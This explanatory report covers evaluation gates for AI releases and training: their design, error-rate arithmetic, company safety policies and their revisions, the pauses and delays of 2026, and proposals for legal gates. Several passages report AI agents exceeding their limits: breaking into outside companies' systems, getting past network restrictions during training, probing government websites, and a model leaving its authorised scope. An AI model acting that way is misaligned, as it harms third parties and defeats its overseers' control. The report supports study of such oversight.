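# Evaluation-gated AI deployment and training: how the decisions are made and how to judge their effect

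## What an evaluation gate is and what it would mean for one to work

An evaluation gate is a rule that ties a score on an evaluation to a decision about an AI system. Developers test a model before release, and often during training and after release too. A gate fixes in advance whether they will hold the model back, limit who may use it, change it, or stop training if a result crosses a set threshold. Software engineers use a similar rule when they keep code changes that fail tests from reaching users. Companies began to publish policies with such rules for the most capable AI models in September 2023. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies by December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

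Gates hold back some models that would have served people well. Whether a gate does more good than harm depends on more than the quality of its test.

### The parts of a gate

A full description of a gate includes what the evaluators measure, what the threshold is, what happens when a score crosses it, who decides, and who may override the decision.

*AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents (systems in which a language model carries out a task over many steps), formally defines its gate as a function that takes the verdicts from a set of test scenarios and a measure of how much the tests covered, and returns deploy, block or manual review. It returns deploy only if the suite as a whole passes and coverage reaches a set minimum. It returns block if the suite fails, and manual review if the verdict is inconclusive or the suite passes with too little coverage. A stricter team could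 choose to block on an inconclusive verdict instead.

Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) describe *EnterpriseVal*, a scheme for deciding whether a firm should put an AI workflow into use. Under this scheme, the score applies to the whole set-up, which is frozen before testing: the model, its prompts, tools and filters, and the people who review its output. Two deployments of one model with different human review therefore count as different systems, and a change to any component calls for a new evaluation. Each metric has two thresholds. The firm rejects the workflow if any metric misses its lower threshold, and may expand it if every metric clears its upper one. In between, the firm may deploy with extra review or a narrower scope, and sets a date for reaching the upper threshold. The business owner, the model owner and the firm's risk function agree on both thresholds before anyone sees results.

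Their pilot in a global bank shows how much a decision can depend on the exact threshold. The task was to draft sections of credit memos, and one metric was the share of mandatory policy items that a checking step caught. A system built on Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 80%, and the upper threshold was "more than 80%". Applied mechanically, the rule puts Gemini in the middle zone and lets a system built on Meta's Llama 4, which scored 95%, expand. But the pilot recorded no sample sizes or confidence intervals, and Ali and colleagues conclude that the right response to a score that close to the threshold is to grade more items.

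*AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), which covers systems that answer from retrieved documents, assigns each metric one of three modes. A failure on an "observe" metric is only reported, a failure on a "review" metric sends the case to a person, and a failure on a "block" metric stops the case. Certain failures, such as leaked secrets or personal data, always block the case, even if the team has chosen a weaker mode.

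An observe-only metric is a measurement with no gate attached. Company policies can contain these too. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyber capability, so Anthropic continues to run cyber evaluations without a policy commitment to act on the scores.

It is easy to leave overrides out of a written rule. If an executive can release a model that failed, the gate has an override even if the rule doesn't mention it, and anyone who later studies the gate's record needs to know how often someone used it.

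### Four decisions that a score can trigger

Release is the most familiar of the four. Developers release the model to all users, release it to some, or delay its release. They can also use a score to decide whether to start a training run or let one continue. METR found that nine of the twelve company policies contain conditions for halting deployment and eight contain conditions for halting development.

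A third decision is whether to restrict, alter or replace with an earlier version a model that people already use. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) gives an imagined example, without data, of a model whose toxic output rises after alignment training. The developer's pipeline blocks the model, returns to the last version that passed and reruns the tests. A safety lead then signs off on the repair. The same steps would apply to a model in use.

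The fourth decision is made during a single task. A second model, usually called a critic, monitors an agent and estimates how likely the attempt is to fail. If that likelihood is high enough, the system undoes the agent's last step or inserts a warning.

Depending on the decision, a false alarm delays a release, idles a training run, takes a sound model away from its users or spoils a task that was going well. A company makes few release decisions in a year, while researchers can run an agent on hundreds of tasks, once with the critic and once without. Evidence about single-task intervention is therefore much easier to collect than evidence about release, but it should not be used as a substitute for the missing evidence about release.

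### An example with 100 candidates

Suppose a developer runs 100 candidates through a gate. Each candidate is a model or a checkpoint (a saved stage of a training run). Twenty are unacceptable, meaning they would breach the release requirement regardless of their test scores, so the base rate of unacceptable candidates is 20%. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026), a mathematical study of release gates, defines two error rates. The miss rate is the probability that an unacceptable candidate passes a given test, and the false-alarm rate is the probability that an acceptable candidate fails it. Suppose the gate is a single test with a miss rate of 25% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

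| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Acceptable | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

If the developer releases the 77 models that pass and discards the rest, 5 of the 77 released models (6.5%) are unacceptable, compared with 20% if there were no gate. The developer also discards 8 acceptable models.

The 6.5% depends on both the test and the pool of candidates. In Pollanen's formula, the share of passing candidates that are acceptable is 1 / (1 + Ωq/σ), where Ω is the number of unacceptable candidates per acceptable one, q is the probability that an unacceptable candidate clears the gate, and σ is the probability that an acceptable one does. For this pool, that gives 1 / (1 + 0.25 × 0.25 / 0.90), or 93.5%, which leaves 6.5% unacceptable. If half the candidates in the pool were unacceptable, 21.7% of those that passed the same test would be unacceptable.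 Pollanen gives an example with 1,000 flawed candidates for every 10 good ones. For 99% of cleared models to be acceptable in that case, flawed candidates must clear the gate at no more than one ten-thousandth of the rate of good ones.

Suppose engineers instead patch the 23 failed models and release them too. If the patch repairs nothing, all 100 models reach users and the unacceptable share is again 20%, even though the test still has a 25% miss rate and a 10% false-alarm rate.

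A patch that works some of the time gives a result in between. If it repairs a fraction f of the 15 unacceptable models that failed and breaks none of the acceptable ones, then 5 + 15(1 − f) of the 100 released models are unacceptable. The patch would have to repair about nine in ten of those 15 models to match the 6.5% that came from discarding the failures.

### Accuracy, influence and effect

People who ask whether a gate works may be asking whether the score is accurate, whether it changed the decision, or whether the changed decision improved outcomes. In the example with the useless patch, the score was fairly accurate and changed the decision, but the changed decision did not improve outcomes.

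Much technical work addresses the accuracy of evaluations. For example, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Carroll, 2026) finds that simulating a model's use gives informative estimates of how often it will misbehave after release. A developer could still ignore such a forecast or act on it badly.

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades, because a diagnostic test helps a patient mainly through what the doctor does next. In *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes*, Staub, Lord and colleagues (2012) treat accuracy, the change in the doctor's plan and the patient's health as separate links, and show that one may not lead to the next. In one of their examples, a trial on low back pain, MRI and CT scans made doctors more confident in their diagnoses without changing the treatment plans. In another, MRI finds breast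 tumours that conventional imaging misses, and women with such findings often have more extensive surgery, but it was uncertain whether the larger operation improves their health. *Defining the clinical pathway in cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* gives a medical counterpart to the useless patch: a test with 99% accuracy may do nothing for patients if no effective treatment exists.

A changed decision may be a poor proxy for a better outcome. *Systematic review of the effects of care provided* cites an analysis of a large sample of randomised trials of diagnostic tests, in which the effects on further tests and treatments did not correlate with the effects on patients. This evidence is about doctors and patients and gives no estimate for any AI gate, but it is a reason not to treat action on a score as proof of benefit.

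A gate could also have an effect without ever stopping a model, if developers train more carefully because they know the test is coming. Staub and colleagues mention a similar effect in medicine, where back-pain patients who had scans had slightly better outcomes, which researchers attribute to reassurance.

A school programme in Wisconsin shows how the three answers can differ for the same system. From 2012 the state's education department gave schools a score for each middle-school student's risk of not graduating on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that the score sorted students well. Nearly 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, against 70% of those labelled high-risk. It is less clear how much the score influenced what schools did. The department recommended, but did not require, that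 schools attend to high-risk students first. About two-thirds of schools regularly logged in to the system, which is evidence that staff looked at the scores but not that they acted on them. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody systematically collected data on the help that schools gave in response.

Perdomo and colleagues used the cut-offs between risk categories to estimate that a higher-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%. This range is compatible with both no benefit and a sizeable one. Without a record of what schools did, it is hard to tell whether they failed to act or acted with little effect.

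### The gate effect and the need for a comparison

The gate effect is the difference between outcomes with the gate and outcomes without it, all else equal. In the example, if the developer discards failed models, the effect is 6.5% minus 20%, a fall of 13.5 percentage points. If the developer releases them after the useless patch, the effect is zero.

Both figures assume that without a gate the developer would have released every model, but staff might have withheld some on their own judgement. If they had withheld 10 of the 20 unacceptable models and released the other 90 models, 10 of those 90 (11.1%) would have been unacceptable, and the gate effect would shrink to 4.6 points. The gate and its results are the same in both cases, so a claim about a gate's effect is incomplete without a description of what would have happened otherwise.

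Only one of the two outcomes happens for any one release, but researchers can come close to seeing both for single tasks. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) ran agents on the same tasks with and without a critic. The critic was accurate, with an AUROC of 0.94. Given one step from a failing run and one from a successful run, it rated the step from the failing run as riskier about 94% of the time. Yet on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, an agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 64% of the time alone and less than 39% of the time in every version with the critic.

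Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails on its own, r the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of would-be successes that it turns into failures. Intervention changes the success rate by p·r − (1 − p)·d, which is positive only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, an agent built on Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, r was about 12% and d about 56%. The break-even failure rate was therefore 82%, so intervention should have helped a little. In the full set of 202 tasks, the version with the clearest gain raised success by 2.8 points.

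Better prediction would have helped little with the agents that usually succeed. On HotPotQA, the Qwen agent scored 57% alone, 51% with the critic, and 49% when the system intervened at random at the same rate, so most of the damage seems to come from the interruption itself. Vasudev and colleagues tested only two simple kinds of intervention and three agent models. Agents also vary from run to run, so some apparent rescues and disruptions would occur without the critic, which makes the net change more reliable than either count.

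A developer cannot release the same model to the same public twice, once with the gate and once without, so a study of releases has to estimate the outcome it cannot observe. It can do this with a control group of candidate models that the developer handles without the gate. Their outcomes show roughly what would have happened to the gated candidates without the gate, but the estimate becomes less reliable the more the two groups differ.

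Random assignment is the most dependable way to get that resemblance. *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* describes the medical form, in which researchers randomly assign each patient to one of two tests, let the result guide treatment, and compare how the two groups fare. Random assignment doesn't depend on how risky a candidate is, so any difference between the groups at the start is due to chance. Such differences can still matter when the groups are small. If the 100 candidates are split randomly into two halves, each half will contain 10 unacceptable ones on average, but anything from 6 to 14 would be unremarkable.

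Without random assignment, the groups may differ in something other than the gate that also affects the outcome, which is called a confound. The bank pilot's comparison of models has the same problem. Graders found that 88% of the Gemini system's citations were sound, against 76% for the Llama system. Ali and colleagues do not attribute the difference to the models, because the pilot has no documentation that the two systems were otherwise alike.

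A confound can make a gate look more or less effective than it is. Suppose a developer introduces a gate this year and compares the results with last year's releases, of which 20% were unacceptable. If better training has cut the base rate to 10%, and models that fail are still released after a patch that doesn't fix them, the share of unacceptable releases halves even though the gate has had no effect. Suppose instead that this year's models are riskier, with a base rate of 40%, and the developer discards those that fail. Then 10 of the 64 released models are unacceptable, or 15.6%. That is only 4.4 percentage points lower than last year, but without the gate the rate would have been 40%.

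## Writing the rule and finding out what triggered a decision

Comparing releases with and without a gate requires knowing which decisions the gate caused. This is fairly easy if the developer wrote the rule down in advance and kept a record of following it, but much harder if the developer announced a delay first and explained it afterwards, as happened several times in 2026.

### What to fix before the test

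Besides the parts of a gate already described, a written rule should specify the version of the evaluation, a deadline for the result and how staff record an override. The table gives a loose wording and a checkable one for each part of an imaginary gate on hacking skills. The numbers are only examples, and how strict a threshold should be is a separate question.

| Part | Too loose to check | Checkable |
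|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | "We will test cyber capability" | Task suite 2.1, run on the final checkpoint, with tools, ten attempts per task |
| Threshold | "Significant capability" | The model solves more than 20% of tasks at least once |
| Action | "Appropriate safeguards" | No general release; access for vetted security firms only |
| Deadline | "Before release" | Result due 14 days after training ends; no result, no release |
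| Override | Not mentioned | Only the chief executive, in writing |
| Record | Not mentioned | Score, reason, name and date go to the board within two days |

The version has to cover how evaluators run the test as well as which tasks it contains, because a model usually solves more tasks with ten attempts per task than with one. The deadline needs a default for missing results. Otherwise, a team that runs late must decide whether a missing result counts as a pass as the launch date approaches.

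Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and an entry from October 2024 lists four ways the company departed from the policy's first version. Staff finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. They replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with others they thought were better. Some evaluations left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason in steps or keeping the best of several answers. In one domain, evaluators did not design their tests to establish the sixfold safety margin in scale that the policy called for.

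Anthropic judged that all four departures posed minimal risk. They count as departures only because the first version specified an interval, a set of tasks and a margin. As part of its remedy, the company loosened those terms by extending the interval to six months and no longer prescribing the margin.

The record of an override should include both the action the rule called for and the action the company took. If an executive releases a model that failed its evaluation, an analyst can later tell from the two entries that the rule called for blocking the model and the company released it anyway. If the record contains only the release date, the model will appear to have passed, and any harm it does will look like something the test failed to detect.

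A developer can also avoid being bound by a threshold by changing it after seeing the result. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has separate entries for two thresholds that the company had revised since its previous report. Frequent revision doesn't prove that anyone changed a threshold to let a particular model through. But to judge a decision, a reader has to know which version was in force that day, and can look this up in a dated log.

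### How much the company policies leave to judgement

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds, or if Anthropic had put stricter safeguards in place and checked that the model needed nothing further. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to hold back without adequate safeguards regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic's stated reason is that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

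The commitments to delay that remain depend mostly on rivals. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from July, covers three situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
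- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good.
- A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic will try to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Outside these situations Anthropic may still choose to pause, as the policy has stated explicitly since version 3.1, but no score requires it to.

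Since version 2.0, Anthropic's policy has not named the evaluations that determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic argued that fixed tests may miss new risks or set off false alarms, and that its best tests change too often for the board to approve each one. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to act on it. They need approval from the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose the same risks anyway.

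The threshold for automated AI research shows how much room this leaves. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automation as a plausible main cause. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective scale (computing power combined with better algorithms) by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. Anthropic concedes in its change log that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

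The word "expects" mattered in November 2026, when Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic made this statement on 10 November. A day earlier, it had released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a system card (a published account of a model's testing) in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true. Under version 3.4, however, a finding about future models does not by itself make an outside review compulsory. Anthropic must arrange a review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has itself crossed the threshold, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The commitment to delay when Anthropic is in the lead does extend to a model that it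 "will imminently develop", but only if no competitor is close behind.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up new ones. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model, and a Critical model also requires them during development. An internal advisory group recommends whether the safeguards are sufficient, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.

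The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Evaluators run early-warning tests with alert thresholds set to trigger before a model reaches one of these levels. Staff then prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable (which is a matter of judgement), and a governance body reviews it before an external launch.

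Under all three policies, a score leads to a review, and people inside the company decide what happens next. This is reasonable, since a test from two years ago may be useless for a new model. But an outsider can't tell from the policies alone what a given score should have led to. A company could keep its general policy flexible and still give outsiders something to check if it wrote a test plan for each model, with versions and thresholds, before testing began.

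*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, supports the looser policy with reservations. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, and it welcomes the new risk reports. But it notes that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting, and it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

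### What set off the decisions of 2026

| Decision | Trigger |
|---|---|
| US government suspends Claude Fable 5 (June) | A reported jailbreak, meaning a way round the model's safeguards |
| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | An attack by its agents on another company |
| OpenAI limits GPT-6 Astra's cyber features (September) | The Critical level in its own framework |
| OpenAI pauses training again (September) | Further incidents with agents |
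| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Alignment tests and researchers' concerns |
| Anthropic delays pretraining (November) | A higher internal standard; by its own account, no incident |
| Anthropic holds back general releases (November) | Misuse classifiers that fell short |
| Anthropic introduces a 14-day wait (November) | The end of a training run |

Of these, the limits on GPT-6 Astra are the closest to a published gate being applied. OpenAI had defined the Critical level before the model existed. It then announced that Astra had reached that level for cybersecurity and reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. Staff still had to choose the restriction, because the framework calls for sufficient safeguards without listing them.

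The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is less clear. According to a timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI halted the rollout because of safety concerns that its researchers raised. Reuters reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Both accounts could be true, but they support different conclusions about gates. If OpenAI stopped the release because a result fell below a set threshold, the same result should stop the next release, but if researchers persuaded executives that the result was worrying, OpenAI might release the next model with an identical score.

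OpenAI's training pauses followed incidents and were not set off by test scores, so they are not evidence that an evaluation gate works. In July its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training. Press accounts disagree about the cause of the September pause. The Press Trust of India attributed it to an agent that got past network restrictions during a training run, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

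Some incidents happen during evaluations, which makes them easy to mistake for test results. KTVU's timeline includes break-ins at outside companies by Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse during cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic found three more when it reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs. A developer that stops work after such an event is reacting to what the model did to a third party, whatever its score. A written gate could cover these events too, for example with a rule that all runs stop as soon as one reaches a system outside the test.

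The suspension of Fable 5 is different again, because a government acted on a model that people were already using. Counting all eight decisions as successes for evaluation gates would credit the gates with several that had other causes.

### The announcements of 30 November

Anthropic announced its three November measures together in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by its chief executive. Two months earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had called for developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. The sequel combines proposals for legislation with steps Anthropic took on its own.

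Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wants to use the time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it). Smaller research projects will continue, and Anthropic will postpone the start again if it finds the improvements insufficient in January.

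Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Amodei denied that a safety or security incident, or a credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These figures measure effort, not how secure the systems are now or how secure they must be before training can start.

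The hold on general releases applies to models that are already trained. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), new frontier models will stay off general release until Anthropic is better at flagging misuse. Flagging depends on classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers. Of the three measures, the hold most resembles an evaluation gate, because researchers can measure how much misuse a classifier catches and how many harmless requests it blocks. To make the hold a checkable rule, Anthropic would have to publish the test and the rates the classifiers must reach.

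The 14-day wait begins when Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, staff may not use the model in research meant to make later models more capable, though they may use it for safety and security work. The aim is to give people time to study the model before staff use it to build its successor. The wait is easier to audit than the other two measures because it has a clear start and a fixed length. But no test decides what happens on day 15, and Anthropic itself decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work.

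Press reports often conflated these measures. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report, led with the hold on releases. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) has a headline about postponing the new Claude's release until January, although the article then describes pretraining. A reader of that headline would expect a new model in January, but under Anthropic's plan, its training would only be starting then.

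The mix-up also matters when measuring effects. Delaying pretraining pushes back the next generation of models, so any benefit or drawback will appear much later. A hold on release changes who can use an existing model, and its effect should appear in misuse during the hold. The two-week wait affects the speed of Anthropic's research and what its staff learn about a model during that time.

### Checking a delay from outside

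Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, makes the main objection to the pretraining delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts, and Anthropic alone decides when the security and alignment work is good enough. On this view, a company could describe an ordinary schedule slip as caution, and no outsider could tell the difference.

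The same commentary contains the best evidence that Anthropic did not invent the delay for the essay. In a prospectus filed on 26 October, before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to guard against theft of its weights. The filing came five weeks before the essay and before the planned November start. Tech Trenches accepts that there was some delay, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

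The prospectus is good evidence that Anthropic decided on a delay and had a security reason for it, but weaker evidence of how long the delay was. The months alone allow anything from 32 days (30 November to 1 January) to 91 days (1 November to 31 January), and only Anthropic's own "at least six weeks" narrows the range. The filing also doesn't rule out that the run would have started late anyway, for instance because computers or data were not ready. In that case, the security decision would have delayed the run by less than the announcement suggests.

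Tech Trenches also tries to estimate the cost of the delay from the share price, which rose by about 7% on the morning of the news. But a major index was adding the shares that same day, which forced some funds to buy them, and Tech Trenches acknowledges that it cannot separate the two causes. It makes a better point by comparing the delay with a longer one. Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this probably used up much of a lead of several months. That delay attracted far less publicity than the six-week delay in November.

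Outsiders can learn more if a company gives them internal access. For a report published on 5 November, METR had access to scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with researchers. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that heavy redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. METR studied the speed of development rather than this delay, but reviewers with similar access could compare dated training plans with what happened.

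Advance registration would make such a comparison routine. Medical researchers register a trial's design before they have results, so that readers can see whether they later changed the outcome measure or the analysis. A developer could likewise deposit a dated plan with an outside body before a training run or a test. The plan would list the intended start date, the evaluations and their versions, the thresholds, and the conditions for delay. After the decision, anyone with access to the plan could calculate any delay and check whether the developer's stated reason was among the listed conditions.

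A developer that wants to keep its plan commercially secret can still register it by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short string that anyone can compute from the document but that does not reveal its contents. When the developer later releases the document, readers can recompute the string, and a match shows that nobody has altered the text. The developer would have to register every plan, since otherwise it could file several and reveal only the convenient one. It could still register an unrealistically early start date and then claim credit for a delay, so an outside reviewer would have to check the date against orders for computing time or staff schedules.

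Anthropic already does something like this for its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves a goal from 19 February 2026 with a target date of 1 January 2027. The goal was an internal method for finding jailbreaks that matched or beat the combined efforts of outside participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses. Anthropic marked it complete on 6 October. Because the date and the standard were public beforehand, readers can see that Anthropic finished 87 days early by its own assessment. The assessment is the weak part, because the company both chose the standard (whether its findings were "more substantial in aggregate") and judged whether it had met it.

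Registration would show when a developer changed its plans and whether it had announced the reason in advance, but not whether the delay made the next model safer. That would require a comparison with what would have happened without the delay.

### Whether the law should be able to block training

Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because people would lose its benefits. He argues instead for slowing down enough to manage the risks, and for a law that applies to every company at or near the frontier. His proposal has five parts:

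- Companies would assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models and audit companies. Under a defined procedure, the authorities could block release, internal use or training if the risk was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access close to that of an employee.
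- A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before it used a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency could extend the wait.
- Authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model that reached a given capability level without meeting the safety and security standards for that level.

The argument for legally requiring delays is that a company that delays voluntarily can fall behind its rivals. Amodei describes six weeks as very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic gave the same reason when it dropped its unilateral commitments in February. A legal threshold would stop rivals at the same point, so a careful company would no longer lose its place by waiting. Amodei would let states go further than the federal law in most areas, and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through lack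 of reasonable care, even if they followed the rules.

Some critics distrust whoever would operate such a gate. In remarks reproduced by Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that the regulator becomes the single point of failure. He objects that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials with power over it. He also expects rules that only rich companies can afford to follow to protect those companies from newcomers. Amodei's proposal covers only developers at or near the frontier, so it spares small firms for now but would apply to a newcomer that catches up.

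Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece, goes further, claiming that regulation would rely on organisations controlled by Anthropic, its investors and its founders' associates. The piece doesn't demonstrate as much control as it claims, but conflicts of interest are a problem in a small field where companies, funders and evaluators know one another. Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff. A law could apply the same rule to licensed testers, though fewer qualified people would then be eligible.

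Other critics fear that the gate would be too weak. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) supports compulsory risk assessments but doubts that anyone could specify a report that a reluctant company could not game. He notes that the main developers already test their models, so requiring tests changes little unless a bad result has consequences. He points out that Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with SB 53, California's frontier AI law, alongside its own policy.

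A statute might also define the power to block training differently than an essay does. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism of a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Calvin reads the draft as overriding significant parts of state law and making it extremely hard for the government to block a model. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had disadvantaged Anthropic, including the delay of Mythos and strict filters on biological questions. That is a fair answer to doubts about the company's motives, but it leaves open how much evidence the government would need to act.

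Foreign competition is the other main dispute. Amodei says US models are usually at most six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If every 90-day wait delayed the next generation by the full 90 days and Chinese developers did not wait, four generations would use up a year's lead. The actual delay should be shorter, since companies could keep training new models with the help of older models and human researchers during the wait. The more new models speed up research, the longer the delay would be and the greater the danger that Amodei wants the wait to contain. Amodei would protect the lead with export controls on chips, while Mowshowitz thinks the United States has more room to slow down than Amodei allows.

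AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* treats domestic regulation as a possible first step towards international limits. It defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are created within a jurisdiction. A law based on this definition would need a measure of capability that regulators could apply before or during training. Amodei's proposal also needs one, because "unacceptable risk" authorizes an agency to act but doesn't specify which result on which test should trigger action.

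## Setting the threshold and the number of tests

How strict a gate should be depends on the harm from releasing an unacceptable model relative to the benefit lost by withholding an acceptable one. A developer that puts a number on each can work out how sure it must be that a model is acceptable before releasing it, and then how many tests it needs to be that sure.

### A limit derived from costs

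Let B be the benefit of releasing an acceptable model and L the loss from releasing an unacceptable one, both compared with withholding the model. If p is the probability that a candidate is unacceptable given its test results, releasing it has an expected value of (1 − p)B − pL. This is above zero only if p is below B/(B + L). If L is 50 times B, p must be below 1/51, or 1.96%.

Doctors have had a version of this rule since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer worked out the probability of disease at which treating a patient is as good as not treating. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* writes this threshold as l/(l + b), where l is the loss from treating a healthy patient and b is the benefit of treating an ill one. A doctor should treat if the patient's probability of disease exceeds the threshold. Likewise, a developer should release a model only if the probability that it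 is acceptable exceeds L/(L + B), which is 98.04% in the example.

The formula is simple, but B and L are hard to estimate, and the limit depends heavily on their ratio. The limit is 9.1% if L is 10 times B and 0.1% if L is 1,000 times B. In medicine, *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how to set the treatment threshold, despite several attempts to quantify it. For AI, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes the question of how developers could apply criteria for accepting risk more consistently, so that outsiders can compare them.

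The classic rule also assumes that the losses don't depend on the probability of disease, but *The threshold model revisited* relaxes this assumption. It probably doesn't always hold for AI either, because greater capability could make a model both more likely to breach a release requirement and more damaging if it does. A developer would then need a new estimate of L for each model.

Anterola and colleagues show one way to estimate the loss for cyber risk. They separate the harm that would happen anyway from the harm that AI adds, then ask how much each form of release reduces exposure to the added harm. As of June 2026, their calculation put public access to the most advanced models above the acceptable range, even with strong safeguards. Only internal use was clearly below that range. They call the calculation illustrative and want better data for it, but it shows that L depends on who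 gets the model as well as on the model itself.

Some published thresholds limit how often a model misbehaves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a provider that will deploy a system only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries and its dishonesty rate on the MASK benchmark is below 1 in 2. A gate needs both thresholds like these, which define an acceptable model, and the limit B/(B + L) on the chance of being wrong about whether a model meets that definition.

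### How many passes to require

The earlier example had 100 candidates, of which 20 were unacceptable, and a test with a 25% miss rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. The table shows the expected results if the developer requires candidates to pass several such tests whose errors are independent, and if L is 50 times B. It leaves out the cost of testing.

| Passes required | Acceptable models released | Unacceptable models released | Unacceptable share | Net benefit, in units of B |
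|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 20% | −920 |
| 1 | 72 | 5 | 6.5% | −178 |
| 2 | 64.8 | 1.25 | 1.9% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 58.3 | 0.31 | 0.5% | 42.7 |
| 4 | 52.5 | 0.08 | 0.15% | 48.6 |
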